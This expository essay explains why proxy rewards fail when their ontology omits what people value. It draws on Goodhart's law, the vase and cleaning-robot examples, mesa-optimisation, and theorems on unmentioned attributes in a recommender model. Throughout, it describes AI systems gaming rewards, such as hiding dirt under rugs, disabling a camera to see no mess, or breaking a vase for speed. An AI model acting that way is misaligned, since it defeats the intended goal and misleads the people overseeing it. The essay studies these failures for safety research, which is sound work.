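# How proxy rewards fail when the ontology they are written in is incomplete

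## Proxy rewards, true targets and ontologies

A proxy reward is a score that an AI system learns to maximise in place of the outcome someone wants, which is called the target. The score can refer only to the variables, categories and objects in some description of the world, which AI researchers call an ontology. A score can fail because it weighs the right things badly, or because the system finds a trick for raising it. It can also fail because the ontology leaves out something that matters to people, in which case no choice of weights could add it to the score. A missing term is harder to notice than a wrong number because nothing in the score looks out of place.

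### Reward, policy and state

Most work on the problem assumes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the method with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the description of the situation that the thermostat works from, here only the room temperature. At each step the thermostat takes an action, which is to turn the heater on or off. It then receives a reward, a number that is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of 70 and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "heater on below 70, off at 70 or above". The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many episodes, training shifts the policy towards actions that have brought more reward.

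That shifting is optimisation. Formally, the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In this setting people's wishes can affect the result only through the function r. Lambert follows the usual textbook convention, on which the agent's goal simply is to make this expected sum as large as possible.

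A householder wants, roughly, a comfortable house at a bearable cost. The thermostat's reward is 1 at 70°F whether or not anyone is home or a window is open. The thermostat can only flip one switch, so it can't do much harm, but the mismatch matters more for a system with more options. U(s) is how good a state s really is for the person whose wishes count, and R(s) is the proxy reward. R and U may rise together for a long time. Proxy failure is when U falls as the system pushes R higher. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the system searches for high R.

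### Why designers use proxies

Designers would use U itself as the reward if they could, but measuring U often takes too much time or effort. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner could judge its work fairly after a few hours of close inspection, but training takes many trials, and nobody will inspect an office for hours after each one. The designer therefore uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. That check tracks the owner's verdict until the robot learns to sweep dirt under the rug. Schools have the same problem because nobody can look into students' heads, as the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza points out in an interview in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). They measure knowledge by test scores,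 which teachers and students can raise without anyone learning more.

Even with unlimited time to measure, a designer may not know how to write U down. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face both problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, while qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Developers therefore train on substitutes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise that network's score. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checkers, which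 test whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. These checkers are narrow, although they seem more objective than human raters. If a checker tests only the final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented working earn the same score when they reach the same answer.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general warning about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, he wrote about British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

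Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. If every bidder at an auction values an item at $10 and bids $10 plus a random error, the winner has probably overbid.
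- Extremal: a very high score takes the world into states where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low beyond their design limits, so a rule that links measured wind to damage in ordinary weather fails in a storm.
- Causal: acting on the world changes the causal links that made the proxy informative. A planner who uses a model of local wind speeds to site windmills will, after building enough of them, have altered the wind.
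- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The four differ in how much damage they do, and an imperfect proxy does not always lead to proxy failure. Under simple regressional noise, a higher score still means a better result on average, though the result is less good than the score suggests. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, credits Garrabrant with the observation that if proxy and target follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, picking the highest proxy value remains the best strategy.

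Errors are more dangerous when their size varies between options. In the entry's example, five of ten options are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because only the estimates with large errors can reach very high values. A wider search makes this worse, since it finds more places where the proxy overstates the target. Arbital calls the tendency of strong optimisation to find those places Goodhart's curse, and leaves open the exact conditions under which it applies.

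Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy assumes that the goal and the proxy are both functions on a single set of possible states, so either function can depend on any difference between two states. The four mechanisms classify how a proxy and a target diverge, but do not address whether the proxy's vocabulary could have expressed the target in the first place.

The paper comes close to discussing that issue twice. Under the extremal heading it describes "model insufficiency", in which someone fits a simple formula to limited data and the omitted terms turn out to matter far from that data. And in its model of the cobra bounty, the breeders change a cause that the authorities had not observed or had assumed to be constant. A bounty from colonial Hanoi, which Braganza describes as well documented, shows this gap clearly. The French government paid for every rat tail delivered. Soon live rats without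 tails were running about the city, presumably left to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The tally counted tails but did not record whether the rats were dead. It makes sense to call this adversarial, since people exploited the rule for money, but the omission was there before anyone exploited it.

The difference also affects how easily errors can be detected. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. A check like this can expose errors specific to one reward model, but it is much less useful for detecting the omission of something the raters never considered, because both halves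 of the data would leave it out.

### Proxy rewards and proxy goals

People specify all the proxies discussed so far, whether by writing a formula, collecting comparisons or setting a bounty. A trained system can also end up with a proxy of its own. Training does not guarantee that reward defines the system's goal, although textbooks conventionally assume it does. Training favours policies that score well, and two policies can score equally well for different reasons.

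*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced early terms for this possibility. In the paper, a mesa-optimiser is a network that itself searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective. The question is whether that objective would match the one its designers used in training. In a toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might head for either. Another example is a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well during training because the floor is the easiest source of dust, but later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

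A proxy goal, in this sense, is a goal that a trained system has learned and that only correlates with the target. Hubinger and colleagues named the problem of matching the specified objective to the designers' intentions "outer alignment", and the problem of matching the learned objective to the specified one "inner alignment". Wang and colleagues use "reward misspecification" for cases where a proxy reward fails to rank outcomes as the designers would. Researchers now use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training.

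Hubinger and colleagues described their 2019 work as "still only speculative", but experiments have since made part of it concrete. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, across 276 pairings, and recorded which one it reached first. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and on pairings held back from the fitting, those scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice about 90% of the time. The agents had stable preferences that training had not required. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. The experiment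 shows that learned goals can be coherent and still differ from what was rewarded, but these are toy agents, and it does not establish that they search internally in the way Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

The two gaps call for different repairs. Training in offices with potted plants may well help if the reward is right but the robot has learned the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner, whereas better training does not help if the reward itself leaves something out. Amodei and colleagues say more generally that maximising a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

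### Dust without vases

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) defines an agent's ontology as the model of the environment it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. The paper notes that the agent's goal may be defined in terms of the model's states or the things in it. A reward similarly has an ontology, which is limited to what its inputs distinguish, so two situations with the same inputs get the same reward.

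In the standard example, Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box and knocking over the vase may be slightly more efficient than going around it. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues worry that nobody can list every such disruption. Even the penalty for breaking the vase requires the reward to have some way of referring to vases.

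Suppose a cleaning robot's ontology has no variable for the vase in the room. Its designer divides the floor into squares and records only how much dust lies on each, where the robot is and how long it has been running. The reward is the number of clean squares at the end of the run, minus a small penalty for every second. On one run, the robot goes around the vase's stand and leaves a clean floor. On the next, it takes a shorter route, knocks over and breaks the vase, sweeps up the pieces with the dust and finishes ten seconds sooner. The two outcomes are very different to the owner, but in the robot's records the floor is equally clean and the second run was faster, so the second run gets a higher reward.

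If a robot's records have no entry for a vase, the designer cannot protect the vase by giving it more weight in the reward. If the records include "vase intact" but the reward ignores that entry, the designer can protect the vase by adding one line to the reward. In both cases the vase is an unmentioned attribute, meaning a feature of the world that affects the target but does not appear in the proxy. Only the first robot has an incomplete ontology, meaning one that gives the same description to two states of the world that differ in the target.

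It also matters whether the gap is in the ontology of the reward, the robot or the designer. A robot with a camera and a large neural network may well represent the vase in its model of the room. If the reward takes only dust, position and time as inputs, that knowledge does not protect the vase, and it may help the robot plan the short way through. The designer's ontology can also have gaps, and a designer who has never thought of a hazard will not check whether the reward omits it.

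What happens to U when a capable system strongly optimizes a reward whose ontology omits or misdescribes something U depends on? Can anyone repair that reward without already knowing what is missing?

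## What it means for an ontology to be incomplete

Write w for a possible world, meaning everything that is true of a situation, including its history where that matters. An ontology then works as a map o, which takes each world w to a description o(w). A proxy reward that has only the description to go on is some function f of it, so its value in world w is f(o(w)). The target U depends on w itself. The ontology is incomplete for U when there are two worlds, w and w′, such that

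o(w) = o(w′) but U(w) ≠ U(w′).

Researchers in reinforcement learning use maps of this kind, usually to shrink a large problem to a size they can solve. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function from the true states of an environment to a set of abstract states. Wang and colleagues describe a similar "compression operator" for language models, which maps many different behaviours to one reward score. But because this operator outputs a score, two answers that it maps together can still have different descriptions, and a new f can then separate them.

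### The half-difference bound

Suppose two worlds, w and w′, share a description and differ in U by d. Any proxy written in this ontology gives them the same value, v. By the triangle inequality, the errors |U(w) − v| and |U(w′) − v| add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. Setting v halfway between U(w) and U(w′) makes both errors exactly d/2, which is the smallest possible worst-case error for this pair.

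The proof puts no restriction on f, so a huge neural network trained on perfect data is subject to the same minimum error as a simple formula. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of methods that solve large problems by grouping their states, gives the bound as a known fact about any approximation that is constant within each group.

A robot's ontology might record only whether a room is "tidy" or "untidy", while the owner of the house also cares about a vase.

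| World | U | Description | Best proxy value | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy, vase intact | 10 | tidy | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Tidy, vase broken | −5 | tidy | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Untidy, vase intact | 4 | untidy | −3.5 | 7.5 |
| Untidy, vase broken | −11 | untidy | −3.5 | 7.5 |

The room starts untidy with the vase intact, so doing nothing leaves U at 4. Taking the long route around the vase raises U to 10, while taking a quicker route through it lowers U to −5. Both routes end in "tidy", which has a proxy reward of 2.5, compared with −3.5 for doing nothing, so the robot will tidy. Even a tiny time penalty then makes it choose the quick route, which leaves the owner with U at −5.

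The proxy correctly values tidying at 6, which is what tidying adds to U whether or not the vase survives. The vase is worth 15, but no proxy in this ontology can depend on whether it survives. If the quick route always breaks the vase, the best a designer can do with the words "tidy" and "untidy" is to reward "untidy", so that the robot stays where it is and the owner keeps the 4.

A designer who has never thought about the vase would probably fit the value of "tidy" to experience rather than pick 2.5. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, the reward of an abstract state is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it merges. If the vase was intact in nine out of ten tidy rooms during trials, "tidy" gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. That is a fair average for the trials. But once the robot settles on the quick route, every tidy room has a broken vase, and the proxy still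 gives 8.5 where U is −5.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the "baseline value" as the value that results if nobody deploys the agent, and treats it as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. Here the baseline is 4 and the ideal is 10. A robot that left the owner at 6 would be worse than the ideal but still worth having, while this one leaves the owner at −5, which is worse than having no robot. Performance below the baseline is not necessarily catastrophic, however, and the paper gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is detrimental but not a catastrophe.

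### How worlds come to share a description

Every incomplete ontology fails to distinguish some worlds that it should. This can happen in several ways, and a designer would have to look for each in a different place.

The vase is an omitted attribute because the ontology has no variable for it. In conceptual modelling, the study of notations for describing a domain, such a gap is called a "construct deficit". In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) found several of these deficits in attack trees, a popular type of diagram for analysing security risks. An attack tree breaks down an attacker's goal, such as getting someone's PIN, into steps, but it has no element for the asset at risk or the people with a stake in it.

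An ontology can also use one term for too many things, which Oliveira and colleagues call "construct overload". Osei (2026) built a simple example of merged categories in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it. The proxy reward counts cells that are empty or covered by a rug, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that hid dirt under rugs averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward, and the one that used the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Osei then trained a network on the proxy in a single layout, and it scored 23 on the proxy without making any deliveries. Osei designed the gap between the two rewards, so the experiment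 shows how such a merger works but not how common it is.

Sometimes a reward describes its own area well, but the area is too small. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies this as an error of scope and gives the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion on to local streets. Scope can also be too narrow in time. Most rewards in reinforcement learning are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot capture some tasks. For example, a reward that takes only the current state as input cannot enforce the rule "leave by the door you came in by" unless the state records which door that was.

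An ontology can also be complete for every world its designer imagined, then become incomplete when the set of possible worlds grows. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a classifier to recognise these terrain types and writes the reward in terms of its labels. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice had not foreseen. The classifier has no label for lava, so its output is meaningless, the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

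Finally, a term may refer to nothing, which Oliveira and colleagues call "construct excess". In an example from de Blanc, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, the goal has nothing to refer to. De Blanc calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. A program that replaces the missing temperature with a default value describes hot and cold regions identically. An empty term does no harm by itself if the other terms still distinguish the worlds that the goal needs to distinguish.

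### Designer, evaluator and agent

The designer, the agent under training and the evaluator each have an ontology. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a sensor, a set of tests, a human rater or a reward model. Any one of the three ontologies can be incomplete while the others are complete.

In Osei's grid, only the evaluator's ontology has a gap. Osei put the rugs there, and the network's input marks every covered cell as covered, but the sensor counts those cells as clean. Because Osei knew about the gap, a repair was possible. Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying some at the end, and mixed recorded demonstrations of proper cleaning into the training. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches.

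If someone other than the designer judges the results, the designer's ontology can be incomplete while the evaluator's and the robot's are not. Suppose a designer who never thinks about vases asks householders to rate each finished room. The householders notice a broken vase, and the robot's camera can distinguish it from a whole one, so the gap does no harm unless the rating form asks only about dust. Alice is worse off because her own labels are her only evaluator. In one version of the lava experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave each terrain, including lava, its own pattern in the robot's raw data, but built no indicator for lava. The agent's input contained the information, but Alice's reward didn't use it.

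When the gap is in the agent's ontology, the agent may be unable to act on the reward even if the reward itself is correct. Suppose the reward subtracts 15 for a broken vase, but the robot's camera cannot detect clear glass. Nobody could predict the penalty from the robot's inputs alone. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a small example of this kind. Once the agent's description merges two states, the same action can lead to different places and different rewards, depending on how the agent got there, so no single expected reward is right for the merged state.

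*An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2025) proves a limit on how wrong an agent's estimates can be when it estimates long-run costs by grouping states. Under a mild condition on the grouping, no estimate is off by more than d/(1 − γ), where d is the largest difference in true long-run cost within a group and γ discounts later costs as it did later rewards. With γ at 0.95, the limit is 20 times d, and Li and Bertsekas call the bound conservative. The bound also assumes that the agent learns from the true costs, so it does not apply if the evaluator has merged the states, because the agent then never receives those costs.

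### Other reasons for a broken vase

An incomplete ontology is only one possible reason a robot might break a vase. If the robot's records include the vase, but the reward subtracts 1 point for breaking it when it should subtract 15, the fault is a wrong weight, which the designer can correct.

Noisy measurement also differs from an incomplete ontology, because repeated readings can correct for noise. If a vase detector is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are independent, a few dozen readings will settle whether the vase is intact. But a thousand readings of "tidy" contain no more information about the vase than one does.

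The robot may also be unsure whether the object ahead is a vase or a plastic bucket. In this ordinary kind of uncertainty, both possibilities are on the robot's list, each with a probability, and a closer look can decide between them. Decision theorists use the term "unawareness" when a possibility is missing from the list and so has no probability to revise. Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on catastrophic performance, distinguish uncertainty about facts from "specification uncertainty", which is a designer's uncertainty about what they want before they have spent the time to write it as a program. Their model assumes that a designer with enough time could write this program correctly over a fixed set of states. That assumption fails if the set leaves out the vase, because spending more time choosing values for "tidy" and "untidy" does not add it.

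Tampering with the reward signal is harder to distinguish from incompleteness. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot tampers with the inputs by disabling its camera so that it finds no messes. The robot that breaks the vase tampers with neither, since its sensors and reward function work as the designer intended.

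Input tampering fits the formal definition if w includes the condition of the camera, because a dirty room with a dead camera then has the same description as a clean room. Treating tampering separately is still useful in practice. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give an agent no incentive to interfere with its reward process, but a robot built that way would still take the quick route through the vase.

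### A severe failure with nothing missing

A proxy reward can fail disastrously even when nothing is missing from its ontology. The clearest example is confusing terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health, and an assistant that sees only the choice may conclude that they enjoy vegetables. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much damage a small confusion of this sort can do.

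One example is a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability p and arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and is sent back to the common state.

Let p be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, the best possible. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of M. Under the proxy, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

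The general result concerns proxies that mix reward with value, where the value V of a state is the reward expected to follow from it. Apart from scale and a constant, such a proxy equals (1 − β) r + β V, where r is the true reward and β is the degree of mixing. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, maximising the proxy gives the worst possible average reward once M is large enough and p is small enough.

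A common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mixture. It assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by what happens in them, but they also consider where each clip is heading. The paper shows that if people choose between single steps in this way, the learned reward is V plus a constant, even with unlimited data. It also describes an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which agents trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

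The ontology in the three-state world is complete. Each state has its own description, the true reward is a function of those descriptions, and changing one number from 5 back to −1 fixes the problem. The theorem covers only this small world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. But this one example shows that the worst possible outcome can occur even when the ontology is complete.

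### Is every description incomplete?

The definition counts only omissions that make a difference to U. Any usable description leaves things out, so if every omission counted, all ontologies would be incomplete and the word would be useless. For example, the robot's records also leave out the maker's mark on the bottom of the vase, and if the owner does not care about the mark, leaving it out makes no difference to U.

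People care at least a little about almost everything, so most pairs of worlds probably differ in U, and an ontology would probably have to be a copy of the world to be strictly complete. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than whether the ontology is complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, and gives a bound that helps determine when it does. If the proxy and the target differ by at most e for every policy open to the system, then the policy with the highest proxy score falls short of the best policy by at most 2e on the target, because the proxy can undervalue the best policy by at most e and overvalue the one it scores highest by at most e.

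This fits with the half-difference bound. If d is the largest difference in U within any one description, a proxy set at the midpoints has an error of at most d/2, so maximising it loses at most d. The vase robot loses the full d of 15, since the owner gets −5 where 10 was possible. If U varied by only a tenth of a point within each description, the loss would be at most a tenth of a point and the gap would hardly matter. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a similar rule of grouping only states with nearly equal long-run costs.

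A designer can rarely rely on this guarantee, because they cannot compute the midpoint of a difference they have not noticed. The error must also be small for every policy the system could adopt, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Those policies depend on the system, so a description that omits the vase can be good enough for a thermostat but make a robot's owner lose 15 points.

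## Attributes the proxy leaves out

When two worlds share a description, no proxy can value both correctly, but a system that maximises the proxy might still bring about the better one. The vase robot brought about the worse one because the route through the vase was quicker. If the route around it had been quicker, the same proxy would have done no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use scarcity to explain when a system will reliably bring about the worse world. Keeping the vase intact took the robot extra time, and most things that people value take time or other resources to keep. If the proxy leaves such a thing out, the system has a reason to give it up and use those resources for something the proxy counts.

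### A partial list and a limited budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, so U rises strictly with each of them. The states that a robot can reach are those that satisfy

C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i.

The cost function C also rises strictly with every attribute. It stands for whatever is scarce, such as money, time or attention. The number bᵢ is the lowest value that attribute i can take. Once the robot has used up the budget, it can increase one attribute only by decreasing another.

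The person cannot give the robot U. Instead, they choose J of the L attributes (J < L) and write a proxy that depends only on those and increases with each. The rest are the unmentioned attributes. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. There are no other assumptions about the robot, so it may take any path and need not know that the unmentioned attributes exist.

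By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the state settles at a final point, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. If some unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. That would reduce the cost and leave room in the budget for a small increase in an attribute that the proxy does count. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the robot would not have reached the maximum.

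The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the pattern informally some years before. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Theorem 1 adds that the extreme is the minimum, because anything above it is a resource the robot could be using elsewhere.

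The proof never uses U, so it also covers a proxy that shares no attribute with the target, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Someone might care only about x but reward y because the two were correlated in the past. If x and y compete for the same budget, a robot that maximises y will drive x to its minimum, and the correlation will disappear. This is one explanation of why correlations break under optimisation pressure.

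Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad. An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, or gains in other attributes might make up for the loss.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer settles for a proxy that is the sum of revenue and engagement quality.

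To put numbers on this, let every lower bound be zero, and let the system start from a plain chronological feed with revenue and engagement quality at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6. One path to the proxy's maximum is this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
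| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting U | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.36 | 18 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The starting state uses only 90 of the 100 units of budget, so at first the system can raise revenue and engagement quality without lowering anything else. After that it has to take budget from diversity and well-being, which still raises utility for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with sensitivity, the extra utility gained by spending one more unit of budget on a given attribute. The sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for well-being, so a small amount of budget produces twice as much utility when moved from well-being to revenue. U reaches its maximum when all four attributes are at 5 and all four sensitivities are 1/10, and moving more budget to revenue and engagement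 quality after that lowers it.

U falls most between the last two rows, where it loses 3.86 while the proxy gains 0.78. Someone who watches only the proxy sees it rise from 6 to 14.14 without ever falling.

In this example, adding attributes to the proxy raises the final value of U, but U still ends below its starting value of 18 unless the proxy includes all four. When the proxy is the plain sum of J attributes, the system splits the budget equally among them and U ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two, 17.32 for three and 20 for four.

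### When the harm has no limit

In the recommender example, the harm stops at 14.14 because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers the case where attributes can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states within budget with utility at least u is compact.

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. For the set of worlds that are within the budget and have utility of at least u, the second requirement means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or lowers utility below u. The budget alone cannot guarantee this, because a world with less and less of everything always stays within budget if we ignore the lower bounds, as the condition does. A minimum level of utility alone cannot guarantee it either, because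 a world with more and more of everything always meets the minimum.

By Theorem 2, this condition is equivalent to the following. For any level of utility, any proxy on fewer than L attributes, and any attribute that the proxy leaves out, maximising the proxy eventually takes U below that level and keeps it there, provided the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness leads to this result because the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value. If the unmentioned attribute can go lower than it is in that state, the robot can lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and reach a higher proxy value. No state with a utility of u or more has a proxy value that high, so the new state's utility must be below u. As the robot continues to raise the proxy value toward its maximum, every later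 state also has a utility below u.

An example that Neth uses shows how much a robot can sacrifice for a tiny gain in the proxy. The example has two features, x and y, perhaps happiness and beauty. U is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. However far y falls, x can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32. If y can fall to −10, the robot lowers it to −10 and U ends near −5.7. If y can fall to −100, U ends near −95.7, and the robot gains less than 0.0001 of x for the additional 90 units of y it gives up.

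Neth also gives a case in which the condition fails. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, U is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot can exchange x for y one to one indefinitely, and each exchange raises U by 1, so the person would want it to drive x to its minimum. Diminishing returns usually rule such cases out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, given two technical conditions on the form of U and C. Most goods plausibly behave this way, since the thousandth unit of ad revenue adds less to anyone's life than the first.

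The paper mistakenly presents the recommender as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when the attribute is above zero. A well-being of −2 would use as much of the budget as a well-being of 2, so the system would gain nothing by pushing well-being below zero. The example illustrates Theorem 1 if the lower bounds are zero or more, but it does not illustrate unlimited harm.

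### Neth's balance conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation for proxy failure. One problem is that Theorem 2 implies harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In the two-feature example, if both features have a lower bound of zero, a robot that maximises x ends with x near 4.25 and y at 0, so U is about 4.25. This is worse than if the world started at (3, 3), where U was 6, but slightly better than if it started at (2, 2), where U was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

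The other problem is that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If U can never fall below some floor, the set of feasible states with utility at least that high is the whole feasible set, which is unbounded. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with a squashed version that always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order and the robot behaves the same way, but compactness now fails. Compactness is therefore a poor test for proxy failure, because it can change when the ranking and the behaviour do not.

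Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude utility functions with a lower bound because they wanted to find out when utility falls without limit, which cannot happen if it has a floor. But most people want to know whether a proxy will leave them worse off, even if the harm is limited.

Neth offers two replacements for compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximises U. Theorem 1 then implies that no state that maximises the proxy also maximises U. The two-feature example meets this condition, because x and y are both about 3.32 in the best feasible state. U is 6.64 in that state, so the robot that ends at 4.25 falls about 2.4 short of the maximum, wherever it started.

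Falling short of the best possible world is a mild failure, so Neth also defines a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), where maximising the proxy does leave people worse off, and fails for a start at (2, 2), where it does not.

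Neth motivates Actual Balance with the example of a university department that counts publications as a proxy for research success. The department can probably let each paper become a little less significant if it publishes many more of them. But if the papers lose all significance and become variations on one paper, no number of publications will make up for the loss. Neth thinks the world in general is at least somewhat well rounded in this way, so some of the things a proxy ignores now contribute a good deal.

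Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose the recommender system starts with all four attributes at 4, so that U is 16. With either community well-being or diversity at zero, U can still reach 17.32 if the system divides the budget well among the other three attributes, so Actual Balance does not hold. But maximising revenue plus engagement quality removes both well-being and diversity, and U falls to 14.14. Harm depends on how low U is when every unmentioned attribute is at its floor, so checking attributes one at a time can miss it.

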